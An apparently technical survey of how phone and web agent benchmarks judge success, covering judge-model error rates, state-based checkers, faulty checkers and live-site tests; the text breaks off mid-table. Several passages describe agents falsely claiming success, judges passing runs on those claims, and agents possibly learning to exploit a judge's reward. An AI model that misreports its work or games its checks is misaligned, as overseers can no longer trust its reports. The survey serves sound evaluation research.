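*DigiRL* uses Gemini 1.5 Pro as its judge, with worked examples in the prompt. Each example has a screenshot, a task, a description of what a successful screen should show, and a verdict. For "What's a good restaurant in Portland?", a Google page with a map preview that names several restaurants counts as a success, whether or not the restaurants are good. For a search for hotels in Washington, a page with the query typed in but no results yet counts as a failure. The examples also set how strict the marking is.

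The judge receives only the task and the current screen, so it can't fully check some instructions. For example, if the task is to select the first search result, the product page doesn't show where that product was in the list.

The judge also checks each new screen and ends the run as soon as it detects success. The agent therefore doesn't have to recognize that it has finished, but the judge has several chances to pass a failing run by mistake. If each of 10 screens had an independent 2% chance of a false pass, about 18% of failing runs would be marked as successes.

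The DigiRL researchers report an average error of 2.8% against human judgement. This could easily be taken to mean that 97% of the verdicts are right, but it compares each agent's overall success rate according to the judge with its rate according to people. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out:

| 100 runs | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
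| Person fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both success rates are 50%, so the error by this measure is zero, yet 20 verdicts are wrong.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar result for its own judge, WebJudge, on 300 tasks on public websites. The agent SeeAct completed 30.7% of the tasks according to human reviewers and 30.0% according to WebJudge. But WebJudge agreed with the reviewers on only 85.3% of the runs, which works out to 21 false passes and 23 false fails.

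DigiRL's small error is good evidence that its overall success rates are about right, but much weaker evidence that the individual verdicts the agent learns from during training are correct.

### How a judge's errors change a score

Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *t* the share of successes that the judge passes, and *f* the share of failures that it passes. Then

observed rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

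Suppose a judge passes *t* = 90% of successful attempts and *f* = 20% of failed ones. A weak agent that completes 30% of its tasks scores 0.27 + 0.14, or 41%. A strong agent that completes 60% scores 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. When *t* and *f* are the same for both agents, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*, here 0.7, so 30 points shrink to 21. As long as *t* is larger than *f*, the stronger agent still scores higher, apart from chance.

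The ranking can change if the judge is more lenient towards one agent's failures, perhaps because that agent ends its failed runs by reporting success. If *f* were 50% for the weak agent, it would score 62%, the same as the strong agent, and any higher *f* would put it ahead. A smaller difference in *f* is enough when the agents are closer in ability. An agent that completes 50% of its tasks would match the strong agent's score at an *f* of 34%.

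False-pass rates do vary this much. Xue and colleagues don't list *t* and *f* for each agent, but their success and agreement rates are enough to calculate both. When WebJudge ran on GPT-4o, *f* was about 16% for SeeAct and 37% for OpenAI's Operator. When it ran on o4-mini, a reasoning model, *f* ranged from about 5% for an agent called Browser Use to 17% for Operator. The leniency in this case favoured Operator, which was already the best of the six agents.

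Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, found a case where the order did flip. On WebArena, people judged that GPT-4o had completed 42.3% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. A judge model put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. Over the 78 tasks, this placed Qwen ahead by only two runs, but the judge had overcounted Qwen's successes by 15 and GPT-4o's by six. The judge was GPT-4o, so a bias towards its own work can't explain the flip.

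### Which screens the judge should see

The last screen is enough to judge a task such as opening a news app's notification page. It may not be enough for a hotel search with several filters, because the results page doesn't always show which filters the agent set. Giving the judge every screen should solve this, but some of Operator's runs have more than 100 screens, which can be too many for a model to handle well.

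WebJudge is designed to keep only the screenshots relevant to the task. It first lists the task's key points, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it uses the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's final reply because Xue and colleagues found that agents often reported things that hadn't happened.

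They compared this design with two older ones, including the judge from WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of web tasks.

| Judge | Evidence from the run | Agreement with people, using GPT-4o (%) | Agreement with people, using o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last screen | Last screenshot, actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots, final reply | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots, actions | 83.6 | 85.7 |

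More screenshots seem to have made the verdicts worse, but the WebVoyager judge also read the agent's reply and didn't see its actions. Xue and colleagues attribute much of the judge's low agreement with people to untrue replies, which led it to pass failed runs. On Operator's long runs, it agreed with people more often than the last-screen judge did (76.7% versus 71.7%, using GPT-4o), so earlier screens probably help when a run is long.

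WebJudge's prompt also contains strict rules. If the instruction asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails. If the instruction asks for the cheapest item, the agent normally has to use the site's sort function, so an agent that reads several pages of prices and correctly picks the lowest could fail too.

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has 201 tasks in 20 popular Android apps, breaks each instruction into "essential states". A search for a one-way flight for two adults, for example, has seven, including the right date and the right number of passengers. The judge goes through the run a few screens at a time and ticks off each state it finds. The run passes if the judge finds them all, and the agent gets a partial score if it finds only some. Partial scores are useful for comparing agents that complete almost no tasks.

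This method doesn't require the states to hold at the same time, so an agent that selects two adults and later resets the form to one could still get credit for both passengers.

Chai and colleagues also let several judges vote. On 50 tasks, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 80%. The paper gives a "conservative estimate" of over 92% for the three together. A majority vote would be right 92.1% of the time if the judges' mistakes were independent, so Chai and colleagues seem to have calculated this figure rather than measured it. It is more likely to be optimistic than conservative, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same difficult runs.

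In A3's main tests, the judges' verdicts matched people's about 93% of the time. But the judges passed at most 22% of any agent's runs, and only 3.9% of GPT-4o's, so failing every run would again have produced high agreement.

### AutoJudge and real phones

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* includes MobileWorld-Real, a test of 409 tasks run on physical phones in 104 apps used in China. In one demonstration on real phones, the agent has to find an address in a map app, look up the most popular café nearby in a second app, and summarize posts about its coffee in a third. The phones use real accounts and networks, so a run can fail because a login expires or a CAPTCHA appears.

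Its judge, AutoJudge, therefore has three possible verdicts: pass, failed and environment error. Five judge models each see the whole run, with every action next to its screenshot, and the majority decides. Environment errors don't count towards the success rate. The MAI-UI Team compared AutoJudge with human annotators on 666 runs:

| AutoJudge's verdict | Person: pass | Person: agent failed | Person: environment error |
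|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 455 | 17 | 1 |
| Failed | 15 | 144 | 9 |
| Environment error | 1 | 5 | 19 |

The verdicts agree on 618 runs, or 92.8%. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 71%, so 92.8% is a much better result here than it would be for A3's weak agents.

From the table, *t* is 455/471, or 96.6%, and *f* is 17/166, or 10.2%. The formula can then run backwards:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

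Correcting for AutoJudge's errors would raise Qwen-UI-Agent's score from 92.2% to about 95% and lower that of GELab-Zero, a small model, from 31.3% to about 24%. These corrections are rough because they don't account for the excluded environment errors and depend on AutoJudge being equally accurate for every agent, which can't be checked from a table that pools the agents.

For strong agents, false fails matter more than false passes. Even a perfect agent would score only about 97% with this judge, so small differences between agents near the top may come partly from judging errors.

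AutoJudge is least reliable when it reports an environment error, and was right in 19 of 25 such cases. Mistaking an agent's failure for an environment error raises the agent's success rate, but AutoJudge did this only five times. It made the opposite mistake more often, classifying nine of the 29 real environment errors as agent failures.

### How judges go wrong

Lù and colleagues ran the most detailed test of judges. They had experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks, and tested 12 judges mainly on precision, the share of passed runs that really were successes. The best judge, GPT-4o given a text tree of the last page, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the real successes.

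The same judge is more precise when the agent succeeds more often. A judge that passes 83% of successful attempts (*t*) and 15% of failed ones (*f*) has a precision of 70% for an agent that completes 30% of its tasks, and 89% for one that completes 60%.

Several of the mistakes that Lù and colleagues describe happened because the judge relied on the agent's own account. One agent was asked for the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right position. The judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim and passed the run. In another case, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge passed that run too.

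The judge made other mistakes because it missed part of the instruction. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge's explanation described the cereal as purchased.

The experts also recorded whether a run had side effects, such as buying products nobody asked for. Judges were very poor at spotting these. In tests with GPT-4o mini, no more than 7.2% of the judge's side-effect warnings were correct, so a pass from such a judge is little assurance that the agent caused no side effects.

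All of these judges used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models probably do better. Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the same runs and got a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. But with o4-mini it passed only 47.8% of the real successes, compared with 71.2% with GPT-4o. Much of the higher precision with o4-mini seems to come from stricter judging, and the resulting success rates were further from those based on human judgments.

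### When the judge also supplies the reward

In a test, a false pass adds one undeserved success to the score. In training, it also rewards the actions that led to it, so the agent may repeat them and get more false passes. The judge's false-pass rate *f* for that agent would then rise during training, and the observed success rate would grow faster than the true one. DigiRL uses the same judge for the training reward and the reported scores, so readers couldn't detect this from the scores alone.

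The human check in *DigiRL* is fairly reassuring here. It included the trained agents and, where there were repeated runs, used the run the judge had scored highest, which should favour runs with many false passes. Even so, the judge's success rates were within three points of the human ones for almost all the agents. If an agent had learned to exploit the judge on a large scale, the gap should have been bigger, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

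An imperfect judge can also be useful for choosing training data. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, CogAgent completed 8 of 52 iPhone tasks before this training, 11 after training on all of its own attempts, and 14 after training only on the steps that a judge had approved. People checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on steps and agreed with 43. In an Android experiment with 96 tasks, Auto-UI completed 15 before training. Over three training runs, it then completed an average of 18.9 without the judge's filter and 26.0 with it.

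Lù and colleagues warn that low precision would teach agents to fail, though they didn't train any agents to test this. Their concern is compatible with the gains above. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, about 70% of the attempts kept for training by a judge with *t* = 83% and *f* = 15% are successes. That is a big improvement for a weak agent, but the 30% that are failures could hold back a strong one.

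The same 2024 experiments used judges on WebArena to decide whether the agent should try again, and the best judge raised the agent's success rate by 29% in relative terms. False fails do more damage in this use. A false pass denies the agent a chance to correct its mistake, but a false fail makes it repeat a task it has already completed, and the second attempt nearly always fails. A strict judge is therefore better for selecting training data than for deciding on retries.

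### Errors by human judges

All of these error rates are calculated as if human verdicts were always correct, but they are sometimes wrong. In Lù and colleagues' study, two experts labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed on 89.3% of them. If the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 6% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them on only about 94% of runs. WebJudge's 85.7% agreement is 8 to 9 points below that limit, although the two figures come from different tasks.

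Some disagreements about success come from unclear instructions rather than careless judging. In the 2024 WebArena tests, roughly 30% of the errors by the GPT-4 and GPT-4V judges came from tasks with unclear wording or success criteria, which a better judge can't fix. DigiRL's judge also agreed more closely with people on Web Shopping than on General, where the questions are more open-ended.

Two checks of the Android-in-the-Wild recordings also gave different error rates. The 2024 researchers judged that about 36% of the human recordings they checked had failed, because the rater stopped too early, did the wrong task or got a detail wrong. Annotators for Zhang, Wu and colleagues rejected 28% of a different sample. One group may have been stricter, or one sample may have contained more errors.

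Having more than one person check each run helps. Xue and colleagues used at least two annotators, with a third to settle conflicts. The MAI-UI Team asked experts to review the runs on which AutoJudge and the first annotator disagreed, and the experts sided with AutoJudge more often than with the annotator. AutoJudge's real accuracy may therefore be higher than 92.8%, but reviewing only disagreements can't reveal runs where AutoJudge and the annotator made the same mistake.

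### Correcting the scores

A human audit can correct a success rate without checking every run. It works best if people check a random sample of the passed runs and a separate random sample of the failed ones. Then

true rate ≈ observed rate × (share of passes that were right) + (1 − observed rate) × (share of fails that were wrong)

The judge passes 62% of the strong agent's runs. Human reviewers should find that about 87% of those passes were right and 16% of the fails were wrong. The true success rate is therefore (0.62 × 0.87) + (0.38 × 0.16), or about 60%. Each agent needs its own audit because a judge's accuracy varies between agents.

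Using a stronger model as the judge usually helps, but it also changes the scores. On the same set of runs, Operator's success rate was 71.8% when WebJudge used GPT-4o, 58.3% when it used o4-mini, and 61.3% when people judged. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if they came from the same judge model with the same prompt.

Testers can also combine a judge with a program that checks the result. In Lù and colleagues' data, the benchmarks' own programs had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any of the 12 judges, but passed only 55.9% of the real successes. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Accepting only runs that pass both the program and the judge should leave fewer false passes in training data, but would discard at least 44% of the successes. Mixed scoring like KnowU-Bench's uses the judge only for what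 a program can't check.

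## Checking success by reading the device's state

On an emulator, a program can check whether an agent sent a message by reading the phone's message database, whereas a judge model has to work it out from screenshots. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a live test built on this principle, with 116 kinds of task in 20 Android apps.

State checks work only if the checking program can read the app's data. AndroidWorld therefore uses apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone. Some, such as Settings and Contacts, come with Android. Others are open-source apps, such as Simple Calendar Pro and the note-taking app Markor. These requirements rule out the shopping sites in Android-in-the-Wild.

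### One AndroidWorld task from template to verdict

Each kind of task is a template with blanks. One of them reads "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". A run then has five stages:

1. The harness fills the blanks at random, say with 555-0142 and "Running late". A number called a seed controls the random choices, so another team can generate the same task.
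2. It sets the emulator's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 and empties the message database. The emulator is always a Pixel 6 with Android 13 and fixed versions of the apps.
3. The agent receives the completed instruction and acts until it declares that it has finished or reaches the step limit, usually about twice the number of steps a person needed.
4. A checking program searches the message database for "Running late" addressed to 555-0142. The agent scores 1 if the message is there and 0 if it isn't.
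5. The program empties the database again, so that nothing carries over to the next task.

The agent can open the wrong app first, or mistype the message and correct it, without losing credit. The run fails if a digit in the phone number is wrong.

The random values can change how hard a task is. In the expense app, for example, the "Housing" category is visible immediately, but "Food" appears only after a sideways scroll, which the researchers' agent never discovered. Many tasks also include decoys. When the agent has to delete the events on a certain day, the set-up adds events on other days that should stay.

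Some instructions combine two goals, such as writing a note and texting its contents to someone, and the agent earns half a point for each. A few results are impractical to read from storage. For example, to check that the agent has set a timer without starting it, the program reads the digits from the screen's text tree instead.

### WebArena's self-hosted websites

WebArena (2023) takes a similar approach to websites. Testers run the websites on their own servers, so they control the content and a program can inspect the results. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which uses 400 of WebArena's 812 tasks, describes four of the sites: a discussion forum, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a GitLab server for software projects. Unlike AndroidWorld, WebArena has a fixed list of instructions, which Rawles and colleagues count as 241 templates with about three versions of each.

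WebArena checks success in three ways. It can compare the agent's written answer with a reference answer, compare the address of the last page with the required one, or inspect a page for the requested change, such as an updated profile. The address check is enough when the task is to find a page, but it is the weakest evidence of a change because it shows only where the agent stopped.

Tests on privately run sites may still not be perfectly repeatable. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent from H Company, reports that changes left by earlier runs can affect later WebArena tasks. For example, an order placed in one task could change the right answer to a later question about order history. AndroidWorld largely avoids this by resetting the relevant data for every task. Outside data can also disappear. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a corrected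 release, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best agent in the AndroidWorld paper, M3A with GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. By December 2025, *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described AndroidWorld as close to saturated because the best agents on its public leaderboard had passed 90%.

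Newer scores come from quite different test conditions. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 85.1% for H Company's Holo4-27B in September 2026. Midscene, a tool for automating apps through their screens, reached 93.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its developers. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports 69.8% with the same model.

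| Agent | AndroidWorld success (%) | Tries | Conditions |
|---|---:|---|---|
| M3A, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 30.6 | One run | Text tree only, no screenshots |
| Lee and colleagues' screen-only agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 69.8 | Mean of three runs | Screen actions only |
| Holo4-27B (September 2026) | 85.1 | Mean of two to four runs | H Company's own harness |
| Midscene, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 93.1 | First try | Developers changed the set-up and some checkers |

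*Coati*'s 86.5%, an average of three trials, is close to the Holo4 score. The 23-point gap between the two Gemini agents can't come from the model. Midscene made the browser tasks less prone to random failures and brought a few checkers closer to what the instructions meant, which may explain part of the gap. The harness presumably explains much of the rest.

Midscene's developers also report 97.4% "within three tries", which counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. If every task had the same 93.1% chance of success on each attempt, it would be very unlikely for any of the 116 tasks to fail all three. Three did, so the remaining failures are concentrated in a few hard tasks. A likely example is transcribing the text shown in each frame of a video. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld*, a page of task-by-task results, covers three agents that scored 76.7%, 91.4% and 94.8%,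 and none of them completed that task.

### What it means to pass the human score

The human score comes from two software engineers, who had one attempt at each task on an emulator. Most of their errors were misunderstandings or small slips, such as a wrong file extension, and others happened because they didn't know the app. The 80% is therefore a fair estimate of how a capable person does on the first try in unfamiliar apps. Someone who used Markor every day would probably do better.

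Developers can run the same 116 templates as often as they like while they improve their agent's prompts and harness. Randomizing names and dates doesn't prevent this, because the kinds of task stay the same.

The human score is also imprecise. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, an 80% success rate on 116 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, so an agent at 85% isn't clearly ahead of humans, but one above 90% is. Agents above 90% probably follow exact instructions in these apps more reliably than a newcomer does. Their scores are much weaker evidence that they could run someone's phone better than its owner, because AndroidWorld's instructions leave little out, more than 90% of its tasks stay within one app, and none requires a login.

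### What the final state leaves out

An agent can do what the user asked and also do damage. In the AndroidWorld paper, the printed check for deleting a file tests only whether that file is gone, so an agent that also deleted the decoy files around it would pass. The printed code is simplified, and the full program may be stricter. By contrast, the printed check for making a video playlist requires an exact match with the requested list, so one extra video fails the run.

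*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tested for this problem in two related benchmarks, one with simulated everyday apps and one with business software. The audit took correct runs, altered their results by hand and put them through the original checkers. In both benchmarks, the checkers passed some runs that changed something extra, but rejected runs with missing or incorrect values. Because the changes were handwritten, the audit can't be used to estimate how often real agents get credit this way.

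Checkers can look for unwanted changes too. The Android tasks in *OS-Omni* (2026) include checks for files that should not exist and for the exact contents of a folder. But someone has to decide in advance what must stay the same, and a phone changes many files by itself during a run.

The final state doesn't show whether an agent took detours. To measure them, Zhang and colleagues mapped each app in GraceBench as a set of screens linked by the actions that lead from one to another. Each task has its own part of the map, containing the valid routes to the goal. A model uses video of each step to label it as on the path, making no progress, leaving the path or returning to it.

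Zhang and colleagues ran 11 models on all 169 tasks, with both step-by-step and goal-only instructions. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) included at least one deviation or loop. Deviations appeared in 37% of the successes with step-by-step instructions and 46% of those with only a goal.

A single short detour is enough for a run to count as unstable, so the 51% is less serious than it may sound. Some of the deviations may also be valid routes missing from the map, and people checked only a 10% sample of the labels. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues kept payments, orders and account changes out of the test, and in ordinary use a detour through one of those screens could do harm.

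They also score how well agents recover. An agent that returns to the path after *k* steps earns 1/*k*, and one that doesn't return earns 0. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate (63.9%) but the lowest recovery score (0.45), while Gemini 3.5 Flash finished only 33.7% of the tasks but had the highest recovery score (0.70). However, GPT-5.6 Sol left the path on only 12% of its steps, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It may have left the path mainly in difficult situations, where any agent would struggle to recover, so the recovery score is hard to interpret without the deviation rate.

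Tasks that ask a question are also hard to check this way, because answering changes nothing on the phone. In AndroidWorld, the agent submits its answer through a special action, and the checking program compares it with the answer implied by the data the program put on the phone. The instruction usually specifies the format, for example a single whole number for "How many {category} activities did I do this week". This works well for simple facts, but the program can't distinguish an agent that found the number from one that guessed it.

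WebArena's written answers are less uniform. *Surfer 2* counts 176 tasks that require certain phrases in the answer and 45 that require an exact match. Phrase matching sometimes credits a wrong answer that contains the required words, and exact matching can reject a right answer over a trivial difference in wording. H Company replaced both with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, which should reduce those errors but brings back the usual problems with judge models.

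### Faulty checkers

Sometimes a checker rejects work that meets the instruction. *ScopeAct* (2026) identifies five AndroidWorld templates with this fault:

- Two brightness tasks require a stored value of exactly 255, but Settings displays 100% for anything from 249 to 255.
- An audio task gives a filename that already ends in ".m4a", and the checker adds the ending again.
- A task to merge notes requires a filename with no extension, although Markor adds ".md" by default.
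- In a task to copy expenses out of a note, the source adds "Reimbursable" to each entry, and the checker rejects entries that keep it.

Accepting these results changed the outcome of 0 to 12 of each agent's 348 runs, or up to 3.4 percentage points. The paper's own agent gained 6 successful runs and a competitor, Minitap, gained 12, so the correction doesn't seem designed to favour the paper's agent. An agent that did everything right but failed these five checks every time would score 95.7%, so small differences between high official scores may depend on these checks.

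WebArena had more errors. H Company's manual review corrected 71 of the 812 tasks, or about 9%. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified has audited tasks and reference answers, and its checkers always give the same verdict on the same run. Scores on the original and these two revised versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Many audits look only for unfair failures. *ScopeAct*'s correction can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has people review every failed run on a smaller version of WebArena and change the verdict only when there is clear evidence that the agent met the requirements. Both methods can raise scores but can't find undeserved passes, which made up about 16% of the passes the programs gave in Lù and colleagues' data.

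A task's set-up can also be faulty. Six volunteers helped Rawles and colleagues find and fix more than 30 bugs before release. But *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automatic check that every random version of a task is possible and requires some work. In a few tasks, the agent must confirm a setting, such as that Wi-Fi is on. If Wi-Fi is on from the start, the final state is the same whether the agent checked it or did nothing.

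### Agents that never see the screen

If a benchmark checks only the device's final state, an agent may not need to see the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents that controlled the phone only through typed commands and received no screenshots or text tree. To delete a video, for example, such an agent lists the files in the folder, deletes the right one and lists them again. A screen-based agent took seven steps for the same task.

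The table compares two of these agents with three that use the screen. The MobileWorld column covers 117 tasks and excludes those that involve asking the user questions or using outside tools. All scores are averages over three seeds.

| Agent | Interface | AndroidWorld, all 116 tasks (%) | AndroidWorld, 103 command-solvable tasks (%) | MobileWorld (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8 | 80.9 | 51.9 |
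| mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7 | 79.6 | 43.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3 | 71.6 | 43.2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1 | 69.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8 | 62.4 | 13.3 |

Gu and colleagues also wrote command-line solutions themselves, with help from a language model, for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, so an agent could in principle score 88.8% without seeing the screen. They found none for the other 13, which involve things like taking photos, drawing by hand or reading a photographed receipt. Judging by its two AndroidWorld scores, GUI-Owl completed about half of those 13.

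The command-line agents in Gu and colleagues' experiment used large commercial models, while the screen-based ones used much smaller open models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that commands are a better way to operate a phone, although Gu and colleagues describe the interface as the main difference between the agents. Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 69.8% of AndroidWorld with screen actions alone, 74.4% when it could also run commands, and 77.3% when it could use small programs that a model had written for the apps. The standard deviations over three runs were 2 to 3 points, so a benefit from commands is plausible but not certain.

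Commands have a clear advantage when a task involves many items. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 task templates that suit them, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or listing the three largest spending categories. Command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of these tasks, and screen-based agents completed 22% to 33%. The researchers chose the tasks because they are hard to do on a touchscreen, so the gap is weak evidence about phone use in general.

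An AndroidWorld score measures how often an agent gets the phone into the right state by any means its harness permits. The score measures use of the screen only if the harness restricts the agent to taps, swipes and typing, and even then the agent may read a text tree of the screen's elements instead of looking at a screenshot. M3A's record of 30.6% came from the text tree alone, while a version that also received screenshots scored 25.4%.

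Direct access also weakens the check. A record in an app's database is good evidence that the app did something if the agent could act only through the app, but an agent that can write to the database could have added the record itself.

### MobileWorld

Because AndroidWorld no longer separates the best agents well, researchers have built harder tests that also check success by reading the device's state. MobileWorld has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 62% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. Kong and colleagues ran the same GPT-5 agent on both and counted an average of 27.8 steps per task in MobileWorld and 14.3 in AndroidWorld.

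To include messaging, social media and shopping while still checking state, the researchers run open-source substitutes on their own servers, much as WebArena does. For example, Mattermost replaces Slack and Mastodon replaces X. The checker reads a server database in 95 tasks and the phone's storage in 74. It checks a written answer in 22 tasks and uses an action log that the researchers added to the app in the other 10.

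In 45 tasks, the instruction leaves out something essential. The agent might have to email Kevin when no address for Kevin is on the phone. It should ask the user, played by GPT-4.1, who knows the missing detail and refuses to help with anything else. Kong and colleagues score these exchanges as

quality = (sum of *s*/*c* over the 45 tasks) / (45 + *U*)

where *s* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, *c* is the number of questions it asked, and *U* is the number of other tasks in which it asked something unnecessarily. A task completed without a question earns nothing. One question and a success earns a full point, while two questions earn half, which seems harsh on an agent that sensibly double-checks an address.

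Another 40 tasks require outside tools as well as the screen. For instance, the agent may fetch a document from GitHub through an API and then post a summary in Mattermost.

In the original tests, GPT-5 with a separate model for locating buttons did best, with 51.7% overall and 62.2% on the tasks that required questions. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better than GPT-5 on the screen-only tasks, 55.6% to 54.0%, but managed only 24.4% when it had to ask. It averaged 0.36 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 1.11, so it often failed to ask at all. (The scores for the three kinds of task don't average to the overall figures, possibly because some runs are missing from them.)

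Gu and colleagues report 51.9% for Claude Code on screen-only tasks alone, so the right comparison is GPT-5's 54.0%. The developers of another model, Seed-1.8, report 52.1%, but Gu and colleagues could not reproduce this because the evaluation code isn't public. These scores predate the newest models, and current agents may well do better.

### VenusBench-Mobile

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) based the 149 tasks in *VenusBench-Mobile* on what people might want from a phone assistant instead of on what each app can do. The tasks fall into ten categories. In some, the agent has to find out whether an app has a certain feature. In others, the instruction conflicts with what is on the phone, and the agent should ask what to do. For example, the instruction is "delete all 3 notes", but the folder contains four. There are also tasks in which a phone call comes in, the app crashes, or the user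 changes the request while the agent is working.

Success rates were about 50 points lower than on AndroidWorld, on average. Gong and colleagues attribute most failures to perception and memory.

Another test repeats each of 20 tasks in four altered versions: reworded in English, translated into Chinese, in dark mode, and on a tablet held sideways. Even the strongest agents had almost no success, which Gong and colleagues interpret as brittleness. The result may partly reflect a strict measure. If a task counts only when the agent completes the original and all four altered versions, an agent with an independent 40% chance on each would get credit for about 1% of the tasks, even if the alterations had no effect on its performance.

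### AppSim-Bench

*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains working imitations of 17 commercial apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp, YouTube and WeChat. A coding model wrote each app from a specification and screenshots, and human developers tested and corrected it. Because the researchers control the data behind the apps, a program can check whether the agent placed an order or sent a message, and every run starts from the same state.

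The best of 19 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the 557 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at most four tasks behind, so the test doesn't establish a ranking of these agents. Long tasks were much harder. Claude completed 58.9% of the tasks that took a person up to five steps and 28.2% of those that took eleven or more.

On 28.6% of the tasks, every agent failed. Some of these tasks may be faulty, as some were in AndroidWorld and WebArena, but success rates fall sharply as tasks get longer, which suggests that many are hard. The general-purpose Claude, GPT and Gemini models ran in a simplified version of M3A's harness. They could probably score higher with a better one, since the harness made a large difference to Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on AndroidWorld.

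### Realism and repeatability

Each of these designs gives up some realism so that a program can read the result. Feng and colleagues didn't use the real apps because the same task produced different search suggestions on different devices, and a product that one agent could add to the cart was unavailable to another. Tests on real commercial apps, such as A3 and MobileWorld-Real, can't avoid such differences and usually rely on a judge model.

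An imitation leaves out the advertisements, personal recommendations and unexpected redesigns that a real agent has to handle, and reproduces only the parts of an app that the tasks need. This could make a task easier, because the agent has fewer places to get lost, or harder, because a shortcut in the real app may be missing. Open-source substitutes can also change a task's difficulty. Rawles and colleagues found them often harder to use than popular commercial apps, which tend to have more polished interfaces and more shortcuts.

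Repeatability matters more than realism when comparing two agents, or two versions of one agent. A five-point difference means little if the shopping sites changed between runs. Tests with real apps and accounts are better evidence of how an agent will do on someone's own phone, even though it is less certain whether the agent succeeded at each task.

VenusBench-Mobile's results suggest that the choice of apps is only part of the problem. The benchmark uses AndroidWorld's 20 apps and seven more open-source ones, on the same kind of emulator, yet scores were about 50 points lower than on AndroidWorld. AndroidWorld must therefore have been easy largely because its requests were clear and self-contained. Researchers can write vaguer and longer requests and still check the device's state, although a language model playing the user, as in MobileWorld, may answer the same question differently from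 one run to the next.

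## Tests on live websites

Testers can run agents on real public websites, such as shopping sites, instead of building imitations. But they then have to cope with sites that change, block automated visitors and keep their databases private. Web testing moved from recordings to live sites through three related benchmarks: Mind2Web, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.

Mind2Web (2023) contains recordings of people carrying out tasks on 137 real websites. A step counts as a success only if the agent chooses the same element as the person, such as a link or a text box, and does the right thing with it, such as typing the right text. As in other tests based on recordings, the agent can't take a different route from the person's.

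WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live sites and uses a judge model to determine whether the agent succeeded. A language model generated tasks for the benchmark from modified Mind2Web tasks. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected these scores were too optimistic and built Online-Mind2Web to check.

### How Xue and colleagues chose the tasks

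They first checked 650 random tasks from Mind2Web. Only about two years after the dataset's release, 47% of the tasks were no longer possible or had an outdated recorded route.

The final 300 tasks cover 136 popular websites. Of the tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from an earlier live version called Mind2Web-Live, and 75 are new. The researchers left out vague instructions, tasks that a site no longer supported, and sites with strong bot protection.

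The difficulty levels are based on the number of steps a human annotator needed. Müller gives an example of each level in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*.

| Level | Human steps | Tasks | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Easy | 5 or fewer | 83 | Open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin |
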